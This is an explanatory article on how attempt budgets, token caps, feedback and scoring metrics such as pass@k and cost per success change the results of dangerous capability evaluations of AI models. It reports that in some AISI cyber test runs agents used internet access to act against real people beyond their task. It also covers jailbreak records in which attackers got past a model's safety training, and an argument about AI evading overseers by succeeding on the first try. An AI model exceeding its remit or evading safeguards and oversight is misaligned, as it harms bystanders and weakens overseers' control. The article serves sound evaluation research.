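# Attempt budgets and first-try success in dangerous capability evaluations

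## What an evaluation counts as success

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something seriously harmful or help a person do it. Evaluators look at abilities such as breaking into computer networks, guiding a novice through the laboratory work needed to make a biological weapon, or doing AI research without human researchers. They cannot stage the real harm, so they give the system a substitute task, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and record how far it gets.

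Alignment tests, by contrast, check whether a system behaves as its developers and users intend. A perfectly obedient model can still be dangerous if a criminal uses it. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Carter Musheno writes that a dangerous capability evaluation is about what a model can enable a particular actor to accomplish. Musheno wants evaluators to name the harmful outcome, the actor, what that actor already has, and the bottleneck that the model weakens. A hacking exercise on a simulated network covers only part of this. *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), separates tests of a model's outputs from tests of how a model changes real-world outcomes, such as what its users do.

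### Who tests, and what depends on the score

According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some AI developers have published safety frameworks that specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. One such level of ability, called a capability threshold, is being able to help people with basic technical training create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer then tests whether its new model has reached the threshold, and the result informs decisions about further development and release. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind said in the talk *Dangerous Capability Evals* that the company intends its evaluations to trigger some time before a capability becomes critical, and that it has committed to adding safeguards at that point. So if a test wrongly shows that a model lacks an ability, the developer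 may not add the safeguards.

Governments also test frontier models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own evaluations and argues that independent tests complement the developers' internal ones and help decision-makers judge whether safeguards are sufficient. Its US counterpart is CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) put CAISSI's funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, and noted that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

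A US executive order of June 2026 also set up a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that a model that meets the benchmark's threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks its developer for access for up to 30 days before the model goes to the first trusted partners. Little is public about how the tests work. When the administration finalised its voluntary cyber tests in August, an official gave no immediate details of the metrics or of how results would be reported, according to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026). In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the framework was still unpublished. An outsider could not tell from these reports how many attempts a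 model would get or how much computing power it could use.

### One task, several verdicts

Those details can decide the result. In an invented example, an evaluator builds a simulated network for a small accounting firm, gives an AI a junior employee's login, and hides a string of random characters, which security testers call a flag, on the payroll server. Reaching the flag takes ten steps, each dependent on the one before, and the AI solves the task if it submits the right string.

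A language model only produces text, so the evaluator needs a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Together, the model and scaffold form an agent. The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA use much the same definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), where an agent system is at least one model plus scaffolding software that equips it with tools. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluators always measure the model and the scaffold working together. This means a poor scaffold can make a strong model look weak. Hardware also matters somewhat. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on one coding benchmark differed by 6 percentage points between the most and least generous machine set-ups.

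For the payroll task, the evaluator might provide a command line and a programming language. Whether to provide internet access is a harder choice. AISI gave agents access in a cyber evaluation because a real attacker would have it, but in a small number of runs the agents used it to act against real people, beyond the remit of their task. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, then announced in October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that most evaluation activity could resume with tighter controls on internet access. Such restrictions are prudent, but they may leave the agent with fewer resources than an attacker would give it.

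An attempt, or run, is one independent start on the task, and it ends when the model succeeds, fails or reaches a limit. The attempt budget is the number of attempts the evaluator allows per task. Models vary from run to run even under identical conditions, so a single attempt is a small sample. Each attempt has to start from a clean copy of the network. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) reset their test environment every time because changes left by one attempt could help or hinder the next.

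The evaluator must also cap the length of each attempt, usually in tokens, which are fragments of words. The token budget limits how much text the model may read and write before the attempt ends. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of the tasks in a suite of narrow cyber tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. AISI also tested models on a cyber range (a simulated network for a multi-step attack) that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

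The evaluator must also decide whether to tell the model when an answer is wrong and let it continue, or to accept the answer without comment. Credit can be given only for capturing the flag or also for steps completed along the way. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used both scoring rules for cyber tests, counting captured flags on 71 short tasks and progress through 32 milestones on the long cyber range.

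Now suppose the evaluator runs the same model five times on the payroll task, with 50 million tokens per attempt, one submission and no feedback:

- Attempt 1 completes eight of the ten steps and runs out of tokens.
- Attempt 2 captures the flag after 11 million tokens.
- Attempt 3 finds a decoy string in a test folder, submits it and ends.
- Attempt 4 captures the flag after 34 million tokens.
- Attempt 5 goes round in circles on one machine until the tokens run out.

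After 2.5 million tokens each, the attempts had completed an average of three steps. The evaluator could truthfully report any of the following.

| What the evaluator reports | Result |
|---|---|
| Flag captured on the first attempt | Fail |
| Flag captured within 2.5 million tokens | 0 of 5 attempts |
| Average share of steps completed within 2.5 million tokens | 30% |
| Flag captured within 50 million tokens | 2 of 5 attempts |
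| At least one success in five attempts | Pass |
| At least two successes in five attempts | Pass |
| Success in all five attempts | Fail |

With feedback, the model might have recovered from the decoy in attempt 3, raising the total to three successes in five. It might also have stopped repeating itself in attempt 5 if the prompt had been better. Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean trying to get the best performance from a model, whether through prompts, tools, a larger budget or further training. Weak elicitation is a concern when the model fails, because someone else may later try harder with the same model.

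### Possible success and dependable success

Three measures are common in published results. Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over all the tasks in a test. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, also averaged over tasks. Under pass@20, for example, a model passes a task if any of twenty attempts succeeds. All-of-k reliability is the probability that every one of k attempts succeeds. Evaluators often estimate pass@1 by averaging several attempts, so the score doesn't show whether the first attempt succeeded. In the payroll example, the pass@1 estimate is 40%, although the first attempt failed.

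The three measures can give very different scores for the same model. Li and Ko's team gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 harmless office tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.35% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but it averaged 51.70% on a single attempt and solved only 10.93% of the tasks all 20 times. Claude Opus 5 averaged 66.50% on a single attempt and solved 47.53% of the tasks all 20 times. A reader who saw only the single-attempt scores, which are about 15 points apart, would not know that Claude Opus 5 solved more than four times as many tasks on all 20 attempts. Scores also varied with the measure in *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, where scores for succeeding at least once in three attempts were two to three times as high as scores for succeeding in all three.

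*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines outcome consistency as whether an agent consistently succeeds or fails on repeated attempts at the same task. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent by this definition, so dependable success requires a high success rate as well as consistency.

Which measure an evaluator should use depends on what the decision-maker wants to know. If the question is whether a determined actor could ever succeed with the model's help, pass@k with a generous budget is the natural measure, and a single attempt with a tight cap is close to useless. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that attackers need only one success and can keep trying until they get it. McFadyen and Jorgensen's team used a somewhat stricter measure they call reach, the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of five attempts,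 which excludes lucky one-off successes. The model passes the payroll task under both measures.

A decision-maker may instead want to know whether anyone could count on success. This matters when an attacker gets one chance or would lose access after a failure, and when an agent has to complete many steps in a row without a person checking. Pass@1 and all-of-k reliability are suitable measures here. For ordinary products, Anthropic similarly recommends pass@k where one success is enough and all-of-k where users expect the same behaviour every time. In its example, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

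McFadyen and her co-authors argue that results at high token budgets help show what well-resourced actors could achieve, while results at low budgets help show how accessible an ability is to everyone else. The zero at 2.5 million tokens is thus decent evidence about what a hobbyist with little money could do at today's prices, but poor evidence about what a state could do. AISI adds that if performance is still rising when the budget runs out, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. A zero can also result from a broken task, which Anthropic warns is the most common reason a frontier model fails a task across many attempts.

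Pass@k can also overstate risk, because it counts a success among k attempts even if the user could not tell which attempt succeeded. A thief who has the payroll file knows the attack worked, but a novice with twenty AI-written laboratory protocols may be unable to tell which one is sound. Pass@k also treats each attempt as a fresh start, whereas the owner of a real network may notice a failed intrusion and close the gap before the next attempt.

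### Success on the first try is not error-free work

First-try success means success on the first independent attempt at a task, with no earlier attempts to learn from. The agent can still make mistakes during that attempt. Attempt 2 on the payroll task used 11 million tokens, enough for an agent to try dozens of wrong passwords, crash a program, misread an error message and start again from an earlier step. AISI describes a single long attempt as giving an agent room to explore and fix mistakes. If attempt 2 had come first, the evaluator would have recorded a first-try success regardless of any such errors.

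McFadyen's experiments show the trial and error within a single attempt, because they allowed up to 999 submissions per attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many disciplines, scores rose by 17.3 percentage points between the first submission and the best level reached. Those extra successes all came after at least one wrong answer, yet each counts as one successful attempt. The number of attempts is therefore a poor guide to how much an observer would have seen. A wrong password that goes unnoticed in a sealed test environment may be recorded in a security log on a live network.

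One argument about oversight depends on this distinction. People who try something difficult and harmful usually fail a few times before they succeed, and each failure gives others a chance to notice. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), a mathematical model of layered defences, treats every attempt as an opportunity for detection. An AI that succeeds on its first try, where people need trial and error, might remove those warning signals, so that overseers notice nothing until the harm occurs. Whether it would do so depends on how reliably models succeed at dangerous tasks, how many noticeable errors a successful attempt still contains, and whether failed attempts were what alerted overseers in the past.

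## The mathematics of repeated attempts

An evaluator who wants to know what an attacker could do with a hundred attempts can seldom run that many on every task. Evaluators usually run five or ten and calculate the likely result of a hundred from those. Most of the arithmetic is short, but the assumptions behind it cause more trouble, especially the assumptions that attempts are independent and that somebody can tell which one worked.

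### Estimating pass@k

Pass@k comes from research on models that write computer code, where a program counts as correct if it passes a set of automatic tests. Kulal and colleagues used the measure in 2019 in the most direct way: they generated k programs per problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed. The result is noisy, because each problem contributes a single yes or no. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, generated more programs than they needed (200 per problem, for values of k up to 100) and used all of them. If n attempts at a task include c successes, their estimate is

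pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures. Subtracting it from 1 leaves the share with at least one success, and averaging over tasks gives the benchmark's score.

Suppose a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts at a task, and the evaluator wants to estimate pass@5. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and 21 of them include only failures. The estimate is therefore 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

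Chen et al. argue that estimating the chance of success over repeated attempts directly from the observed success rate gives a biased result. For an observed rate of 30%, this method puts the chance of at least one success in five attempts at 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

Suppose a model solves a task half the time, so that its true pass@2 is 75%, and the evaluator runs two attempts. Both attempts fail a quarter of the time, exactly one succeeds half the time, and both succeed a quarter of the time. The shortcut gives 0%, 75% and 100% in those cases, for a weighted average of 62.5%. The formula gives 0%, 100% and 100%, for a weighted average of 75%.

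An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in a particular case. The payroll task from the previous section had 2 successes in 5 attempts, so the formula gives 40% for pass@1, 70% for pass@2, 90% for pass@3 and 100% for pass@4. The pass@4 estimate is 100% because only three attempts failed, so any group of four must include a success. If the true success rate were 40%, pass@4 would be 87%. The formula also requires at least k attempts per task, so five attempts give no direct estimate of pass@20.

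The best temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, can depend on the number of attempts. For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues found that it was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. More varied output helps when only one attempt has to succeed. An evaluator who tunes the temperature for a single attempt and then reports pass@100 at that setting will probably understate what a persistent user could get.

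### What an average hides

A benchmark's pass@1 does not determine its pass@k. If every task has a 10% chance of success on each attempt, the chance that ten attempts at a task all fail is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so pass@10 is 65%. If one task in ten always succeeds and the rest never do, pass@1 is still 10%, but so is pass@10. The table adds two cases in between.

| Chance of success across the tasks | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
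|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on every task | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| Widely spread, with many tasks near zero | 10% | 45% | 80% |
| 20% on half the tasks, zero on the rest | 10% | 45% | 50% |
| 100% on one task in ten, zero on the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The order of the two cases reverses when success must be dependable, meaning that all 10 attempts at a task succeed. The all-of-10 reliability is 10% if a model always succeeds on one task in ten and always fails the rest, but only one in ten billion if it has a 10% chance on every task.

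For a given average success rate, variation between tasks can lower the average pass@k but never raise it, because further attempts at a task the model has already solved add nothing. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) uses Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages of curved functions, to show that putting the mean success rate into the formula for a single task can overstate the average pass@k.

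The Codex model that Chen's team tested solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt, 46.8% with ten and 72.3% with a hundred. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts would have solved about 97%. The gain was smaller because the problems varied in difficulty. Three of them, for example, had single-attempt success rates of 90%, 17% and 0.5%. Ten attempts would almost certainly solve the 90% problem, but would solve the 17% problem about 84% of the time and the 0.5% problem only 5% of the time.

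On any one task with success rate p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks by the same factor with every attempt. The average failure rate over a benchmark often shrinks much more slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined this using records of language models attempting 128 mathematics problems and of attackers trying to get frontier models to comply with 159 harmful requests. On each individual problem or request, the failure rate fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average mostly followed a power law, so once models have solved most tasks, making ten times as many attempts divides the remaining failures by a roughly constant factor.

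The average failure rate falls as a power law because a small group of tasks have very low success rates and keep failing long after the others have succeeded. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, for instance, the average chance of failing all k attempts would be exactly 1/(k + 1), which is 9% for ten attempts and 1% for a hundred. A single task with a 50% success rate has only a 0.1% chance of failing all ten attempts. One model in the records, Llama 3 8B, had no such group of hard cases. Attackers got past its safety training on every request within the permitted number of attempts, and their average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

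In a dangerous capability evaluation, the hard tasks are often of most interest. A small rise in pass@k at a large budget may mean that the model has solved a task it had never solved before.

### When attempts fail together

The formulas so far treat attempts at the same task as independent. This means that someone who already knows the task's success rate learns nothing about the next attempt from the result of the last one. Real attempts may share a misleading prompt, a broken tool or files left over from an earlier run, any of which can make the attempts fail together.

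Suppose half the possible wordings of a prompt suit the model. An attempt succeeds 20% of the time with a suitable wording and never with an unsuitable one, so a single attempt with a randomly chosen wording has a 10% chance of success. Ten attempts, each with a newly drawn wording, have a 65% chance of at least one success. If all ten use the same randomly chosen wording, the chance is only 45%, about the same as for five or six attempts with new wordings, and a hundred attempts with that wording raise it to 50%. The same arithmetic applies to a benchmark on which half the tasks are impossible.

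This means an evaluator who repeats one setup many times may learn mainly about that setup, while an attacker can change the wording. Correlation between attempts is hard to separate from other effects, though. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a fixed budget among separate attempts helped least on tasks with a persistent environment, such as a command line. Correlated failures could explain that result, but so could agents losing their progress each time they restart.

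### How much a few attempts can show

Ten failures in ten attempts are weak evidence that a model cannot do a task. They show with 95% confidence only that its true success rate is below about 26%. This bound is the rate p at which ten straight failures would happen 5% of the time, found by solving (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05. A model with a 5% success rate would fail all ten attempts 60% of the time, but an attacker with a hundred independent attempts would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

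An unbroken run of successes is similarly weak evidence of reliability. After 12 successes in 12 attempts, solving p¹² = 0.05 gives a lower bound of about 78% on the success rate. At that rate, an attacker who had to complete five such tasks in a row would succeed only 29% of the time.

These one-sided bounds are the simplest case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard method from 1934 that also handles mixed results. For the payroll task's 2 successes in 5 attempts, the two-sided 95% interval runs from 5% to 85%. Narrowing such ranges takes many attempts. To rule out a success rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, an evaluator would need 299 failures in a row.

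The bounds apply to independent attempts at one task. One failed attempt at each of ten tasks is weaker evidence about any particular task than ten failed attempts at that task, since a model that solves it half the time would fail a single attempt half the time. Attempts that share a bad prompt are not independent, so ten such failures may provide little more evidence than one.

### Predicting many attempts from a few

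A developer with millions of users may want to know how likely a model is to succeed at least once in ten thousand attempts, which is too many to run on every task. In *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tried to predict pass@k from a much smaller sample. They first examined the flaws in existing methods.

The most common method is to plot the observed pass@k values on logarithmic axes, fit a straight line and extend it. This assumes the points are independent and equally uncertain, but they all come from the same attempts and their uncertainty varies with k. The success rate may also not follow a power law, or may follow one only at values of k beyond the sample. In the team's tests, the extended lines often reached success rates above 100%. An earlier method from Schaeffer's team estimates how success rates vary across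 tasks by sorting the observed rates into bins. It did better than the straight lines but put too much weight on very low rates, so it consistently underestimated pass@k at large k.

Kazdan's team also model how success rates vary, but they fit the model directly to the counts of successes and attempts. They assume that the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two adjustable parameters, α and β. For each task, the number of successes then follows what statisticians call a beta-binomial distribution. The method has three steps:

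1. Spend each new attempt on the task with the fewest successes so far, choosing the one with the fewest attempts if several tie.
2. Find the α and β that make the observed counts most likely.
3. Calculate pass@k by averaging 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over the fitted curve.

The first step puts most of the budget into hard tasks, where attempts are more informative. The result at large k depends much more on whether a hard task succeeds once in a thousand attempts or never than on whether an easy task succeeds 25% or 75% of the time. The widely spread case in the table above is a beta distribution with α = 0.5 and β = 4.5.

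To test the method, Kazdan and colleagues used existing records of 10,000 attempts at each of more than a hundred tasks in programming, mathematics and jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with harmful requests). They gave each method at most 10,000 attempts in total, an average of fewer than a hundred per task, and compared its predictions with the full records. Their own method's predictions were the closest across models and datasets. For some models, its mean squared error was more than ten times lower than that of the other methods, so its typical error was about a third as large.

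The difference was larger in a test on artificial data. With 64 tasks, 256 attempts in total and a target of pass@1,000, the method's typical error was about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 17 for the binning method with its attempts divided evenly among tasks. But the artificial success rates were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, which is a beta distribution, so this test suited the method unusually well.

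*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) extended the approach to all-of-k reliability, using a mixture of up to four beta distributions. The fitted model predicted results at 60 attempts from five attempts per task. Its average error on sets of 30 competition mathematics problems was 4.8 percentage points, compared with 12.9 for plugging in each task's observed success rate. On 3,600 graduate-level questions, the errors were 1.4 and 13.7 points. Once the evaluator had made k attempts per task, direct estimation was more accurate than the fitted model.

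Tironi and colleagues also calculated 95% intervals for the predictions, which were 25 to 30 points wide with 30 problems and five attempts at each. Many dangerous capability suites are not much bigger. McFadyen's study, for example, had 71 short cyber tasks, also with five attempts at each. A forecast from a suite of that size would probably still have an interval more than ten points wide, even before allowing for correlated attempts, which neither forecasting method accounts for.

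An evaluator who made one attempt per task could not tell the four benchmarks in the table apart, even with a million tasks, because each would show a 10% success rate. Singh and Singh (2026) proved a general version of this limit in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*. The pooled results of n attempts per task determine pass@k up to k = n. For larger k, except in special cases, different patterns of task difficulty fit the same results perfectly but give different values of pass@k. A forecaster has to choose among these patterns by assumption.

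They measured the gap using the 10,000-attempt records from *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling. For Llama-3-70B on competition mathematics, 16 attempts per problem would have been compatible with a failure rate anywhere from 0.003% to 7.6% after 1,000 attempts. The full records gave 3.1%. With 64 attempts per problem, the range narrowed to 3.08% to 3.19%. Both ranges assume an unlimited supply of similar problems, so the range from a real evaluation would be wider.

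Singh and Singh also checked the beta-binomial forecast on four combinations of model and dataset, fitting it to 64 attempts per task. On three of them, the predicted failure rate after 1,000 attempts was 6% to 43% too high, which is fairly good for such a long extrapolation. On the fourth, a set of 127 school mathematics problems, it was more than 85 times too low. The model had solved one problem only 13 times in 10,000 attempts and every other problem more than 20% of the time, and a smooth curve fitted to the easy problems did not account for the exception. The absolute error was only about 0.2 percentage points of pass@k. In a suite of dangerous tasks, however, whether a developer needs stronger safeguards might depend on the one task the model rarely solves.

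Singh and Singh recommend that evaluators report direct estimates separately from forecasts, and show the range of outcomes consistent with the data without assuming the forecasting model. That seems right for safety decisions, because readers could otherwise mistake a forecast of pass@1,000 for a measurement.

### The price of a success

A low success rate offers little protection if each attempt is cheap. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, or equivalently the average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate.

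Irregular, a security company that tests models on hacking tasks, gives two examples from one leading model. The first task required the model to exploit a misused encryption scheme. It succeeded in 1.7% of attempts at an average of $3.81 each, so a success cost about $224. The second required it to move between machines on a network and exploit a publicly known flaw. It succeeded in 4.16% of attempts at $40.18 each, or about $965 per success. Many criminals could afford either sum, and Irregular argues that evaluators should treat such tasks as practically solved.

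At a 1.7% success rate, an attacker needs 59 attempts on average, but would have to budget for 175, at a total cost of about $670, to have a 95% chance of at least one success. The success rate is also uncertain. Irregular does not state how many attempts its two examples are based on, but one success in 24 attempts would give the 4.16% rate. If that was the count, the 95% interval for the success rate would run from 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success could range from about $190 to $38,000.

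Failed attempts account for most of the cost. Successful attempts on the network task cost only $7.15 on average, because the model stops when it reaches the goal, while failed attempts can run to the limit of 1,000 steps. An attacker might save a lot by giving up sooner. For example, if every success came before the attempt had cost $15, ending each attempt at that point would cut the cost per success from $965 to about $350. The cost per success therefore depends on the evaluator's choice of limit, and the cheapest way to run the attack may be quite different from how the evaluator ran the test.

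The calculation would divide by zero for a task that the model never solves, so Irregular suggests stating how much the evaluator spent before stopping. A task still unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2. A confidence bound can also give a minimum for the likely cost of a success. Ten failures at $40 each are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, so they show only that a success would probably cost more than about $155.

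Irregular lists other limits. Skilled attackers may have better tools and lower costs than the evaluator, while unskilled ones may be unable to reproduce the evaluator's setup. Prices also fall, so a success that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year. Reporting token counts alongside dollars lets readers update the figure. Attempts and successes may both cost more on a live network with active defenders than in a test.

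The measure suits attackers who can try many targets and lose little when they fail. It is much less suited to a state-backed group trying to enter one well-guarded network, where a failed attempt can alert the defenders or cause a political incident. Such a group may care more about a high chance of success within a few attempts, before anyone detects it, than about the price.

### Knowing which attempt worked

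Pass@k assumes that the user can recognise the successful attempt. Chen's team describe it as the result of letting an "oracle" with knowledge of the tests pick the best attempt. A version of Codex with further training solved 37.7% of problems with one attempt and 77.5% when the team used the tests to pick the best of a hundred. When they instead picked the program to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, without using the tests, the score was 44.5%.

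The gap between finding a correct answer at least once and selecting it as the final answer can grow with the number of attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys*, the share of mathematics problems that Llama-3-8B answered correctly at least once rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. When majority vote or a separate scoring model chose the final answer, the largest increase in the share of correct final answers over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

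An imperfect checker limits how often a user ends up with a correct answer, and more attempts cannot raise that limit. Suppose 5% of a model's attempts are correct and pass the check, another 5% are wrong but also pass, and the check rejects the rest. With a hundred attempts, pass@k is above 99%, but a user who takes the first attempt that passes will be right only half the time.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found this effect on programming problems. A small set of tests served as the checker, and a much larger set established which programs were correct. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the small set but were wrong, and some could not match a single attempt by a stronger model even with unlimited retries. When accepting a wrong program counted as a loss, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with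 free computing. When that loss was larger than the gain from a correct program, it was sometimes best for a weak model to make no attempt.

A computer can check a captured flag immediately and at almost no cost, but testing a laboratory protocol may take materials, equipment and weeks of work. A bad result might come from the protocol or from the person following it.

The cost per success should include the cost of checking each attempt. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model succeeds in 5% of attempts and each attempt costs $1. If checking is free, a success costs $20 on average. If checking each attempt takes $2,000 of laboratory work, a success costs about $40,000 on average, and making the model's attempts free would save only $20 of that.

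Checking attempts is expensive for evaluators too. Chen's team took 200 samples per problem when they could test code automatically, but only ten per problem when a model wrote descriptions of code, because they had to grade those by hand. Evaluations of laboratory work are therefore likely to include few attempts, for much the same reason that a real user could make only a few.

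## Experiments that vary attempts and computing budgets

Calculations about repeated attempts start from a success rate, which depends on how long each attempt may run, how many answers the model may submit, and whether it is told when an answer is wrong. Evaluators seldom vary these conditions while keeping everything else the same. McFadyen and colleagues did so with six models, and their results show how much the conditions matter and how newer models differ from older ones.

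### How the experiment worked

The six models came from two companies: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The oldest dates from May 2025 and the newest from March 2026. Each model attempted tasks from five benchmarks:

- TerminalBench: 86 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer.
- SWE-Bench Pro: 100 software engineering problems.
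- FrontierMath: 12 expert-level mathematics problems.
- Humanity's Last Exam: 100 expert-level questions, none of them multiple choice.
- HealthBench: 100 difficult medical conversations, with checklists by physicians for grading the replies.

None of these directly tests a dangerous ability. For hacking, the team reused AISI's records of ten models on 71 short tasks and five models on the long cyber range. Those records cover a different set of models and only one feedback condition, so the team left them out when comparing feedback conditions and when comparing long attempts with short ones.

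Every model in the main experiment used the same simple scaffold. It provided a command line and Python on the first three benchmarks, but on the last two the model could only think and submit answers. Once the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary, so an attempt could continue past the amount of text the model could read at once. Each attempt was capped at between 5 and 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. The model could submit up to 999 answers, but the attempt ended early if a second model judged at least three answers in a row equivalent.

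Each model made five attempts at every task with feedback and five without, almost 24,000 attempts in total. With feedback, the model was told whether each answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and a fully correct answer ended the attempt. Without feedback, it was told only that the scaffold had saved its answer. In both conditions, the model was then prompted to refine the answer or try a different approach.

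An attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even when the model couldn't tell which one. This inflates the success rate in the condition without feedback. When the team counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

### Longer attempts

To measure the value of longer attempts, the team compared scores at the budgets typical of published evaluations with scores at its own caps. It had to partly estimate the typical budgets because 42 of the 61 published sources it reviewed gave no token limit.

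| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Cap in the study | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

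The last column divides each gain by the size of the budget increase, roughly assuming that every tenfold increase raises scores by the same amount. TerminalBench gained little because its cap was only 1.4 times the typical budget. By this measure, it would have gained nearly as much as FrontierMath from the same proportional increase, and all six models were still improving when they reached the cap. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, an account of AISI's follow-up analysis, reports that success rates on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. Software tasks therefore do benefit from larger budgets, but many published evaluations already allow such budgets. HealthBench, by contrast, gained almost nothing from a budget 625 times as large.

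The gains also varied widely between models. On FrontierMath, the average gain was 11.7 points, with a spread of about 11 points. The two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. An evaluator who used 1 million tokens throughout would therefore have underestimated the newer models most, and so underestimated the rate of progress. On the 71 hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens, so even those scores are lower bounds.

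The Decoder reports that AISI thinks extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. Agents also need more tokens for tasks that would take a human expert longer, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. Any fixed cap therefore excludes the longest tasks, however skilled the model is. AISI now tests models at several budgets and treats a result as informative only once a larger budget no longer lets the model complete new tasks.

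AISI also found that the expected cost per success on difficult hacking tasks falls as the budget grows, because more attempts succeed, and then rises. It attributes the rise to attempts that have already gone wrong, which use up the extra tokens.

### Trying again within an attempt

McFadyen's experiment also measured how much a model gains from answering again. From the first submission to the best level reached, success rates rose by 6.4 points on FrontierMath, 10.4 on TerminalBench, 14.2 on HealthBench and 14.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with the 17.3 points mentioned earlier for Humanity's Last Exam.

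These gains imply that the share of successful attempts that included at least one failed answer was about 10% on FrontierMath, 16% on TerminalBench, 21% on SWE-Bench Pro, 29% on HealthBench and 41% on Humanity's Last Exam.

Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25.2 points when the model was told whether its answer was right and 9.3 when it was not. The difference was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro, where resubmission added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on eventual success. One plausible reason is that models can often find their own mistakes with a command line or Python, but they had no tools on Humanity's Last Exam. HealthBench doesn't fit this explanation well, since models had no tools there either.

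McFadyen and colleagues consider the feedback condition most realistic for tasks that already have an outside check, such as running the code, so it suits tests of hacking better than tests of laboratory advice.

Without feedback, models seldom reached the token cap. On every benchmark except TerminalBench, at least 92% of these attempts ended because the model kept giving the same answer. On TerminalBench, about a third ran out of tokens, and the rest ended because of repetition. A model stuck in this way might do better by starting again from scratch.

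### One long attempt or ten short ones

A total budget of 10 million tokens allows one attempt of that length or ten attempts of 1 million tokens each. Researchers call the first serial scaling and the second parallel scaling.

McFadyen's team cut off the records of the long attempts at earlier points instead of running new, shorter ones. They then used the pass@k estimator to calculate how often at least one of ten attempts would have succeeded. The comparison cannot show how a model would have worked if it had planned for a shorter limit.

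| Benchmark | Total budget (tokens) | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total budget at which ten overtook one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
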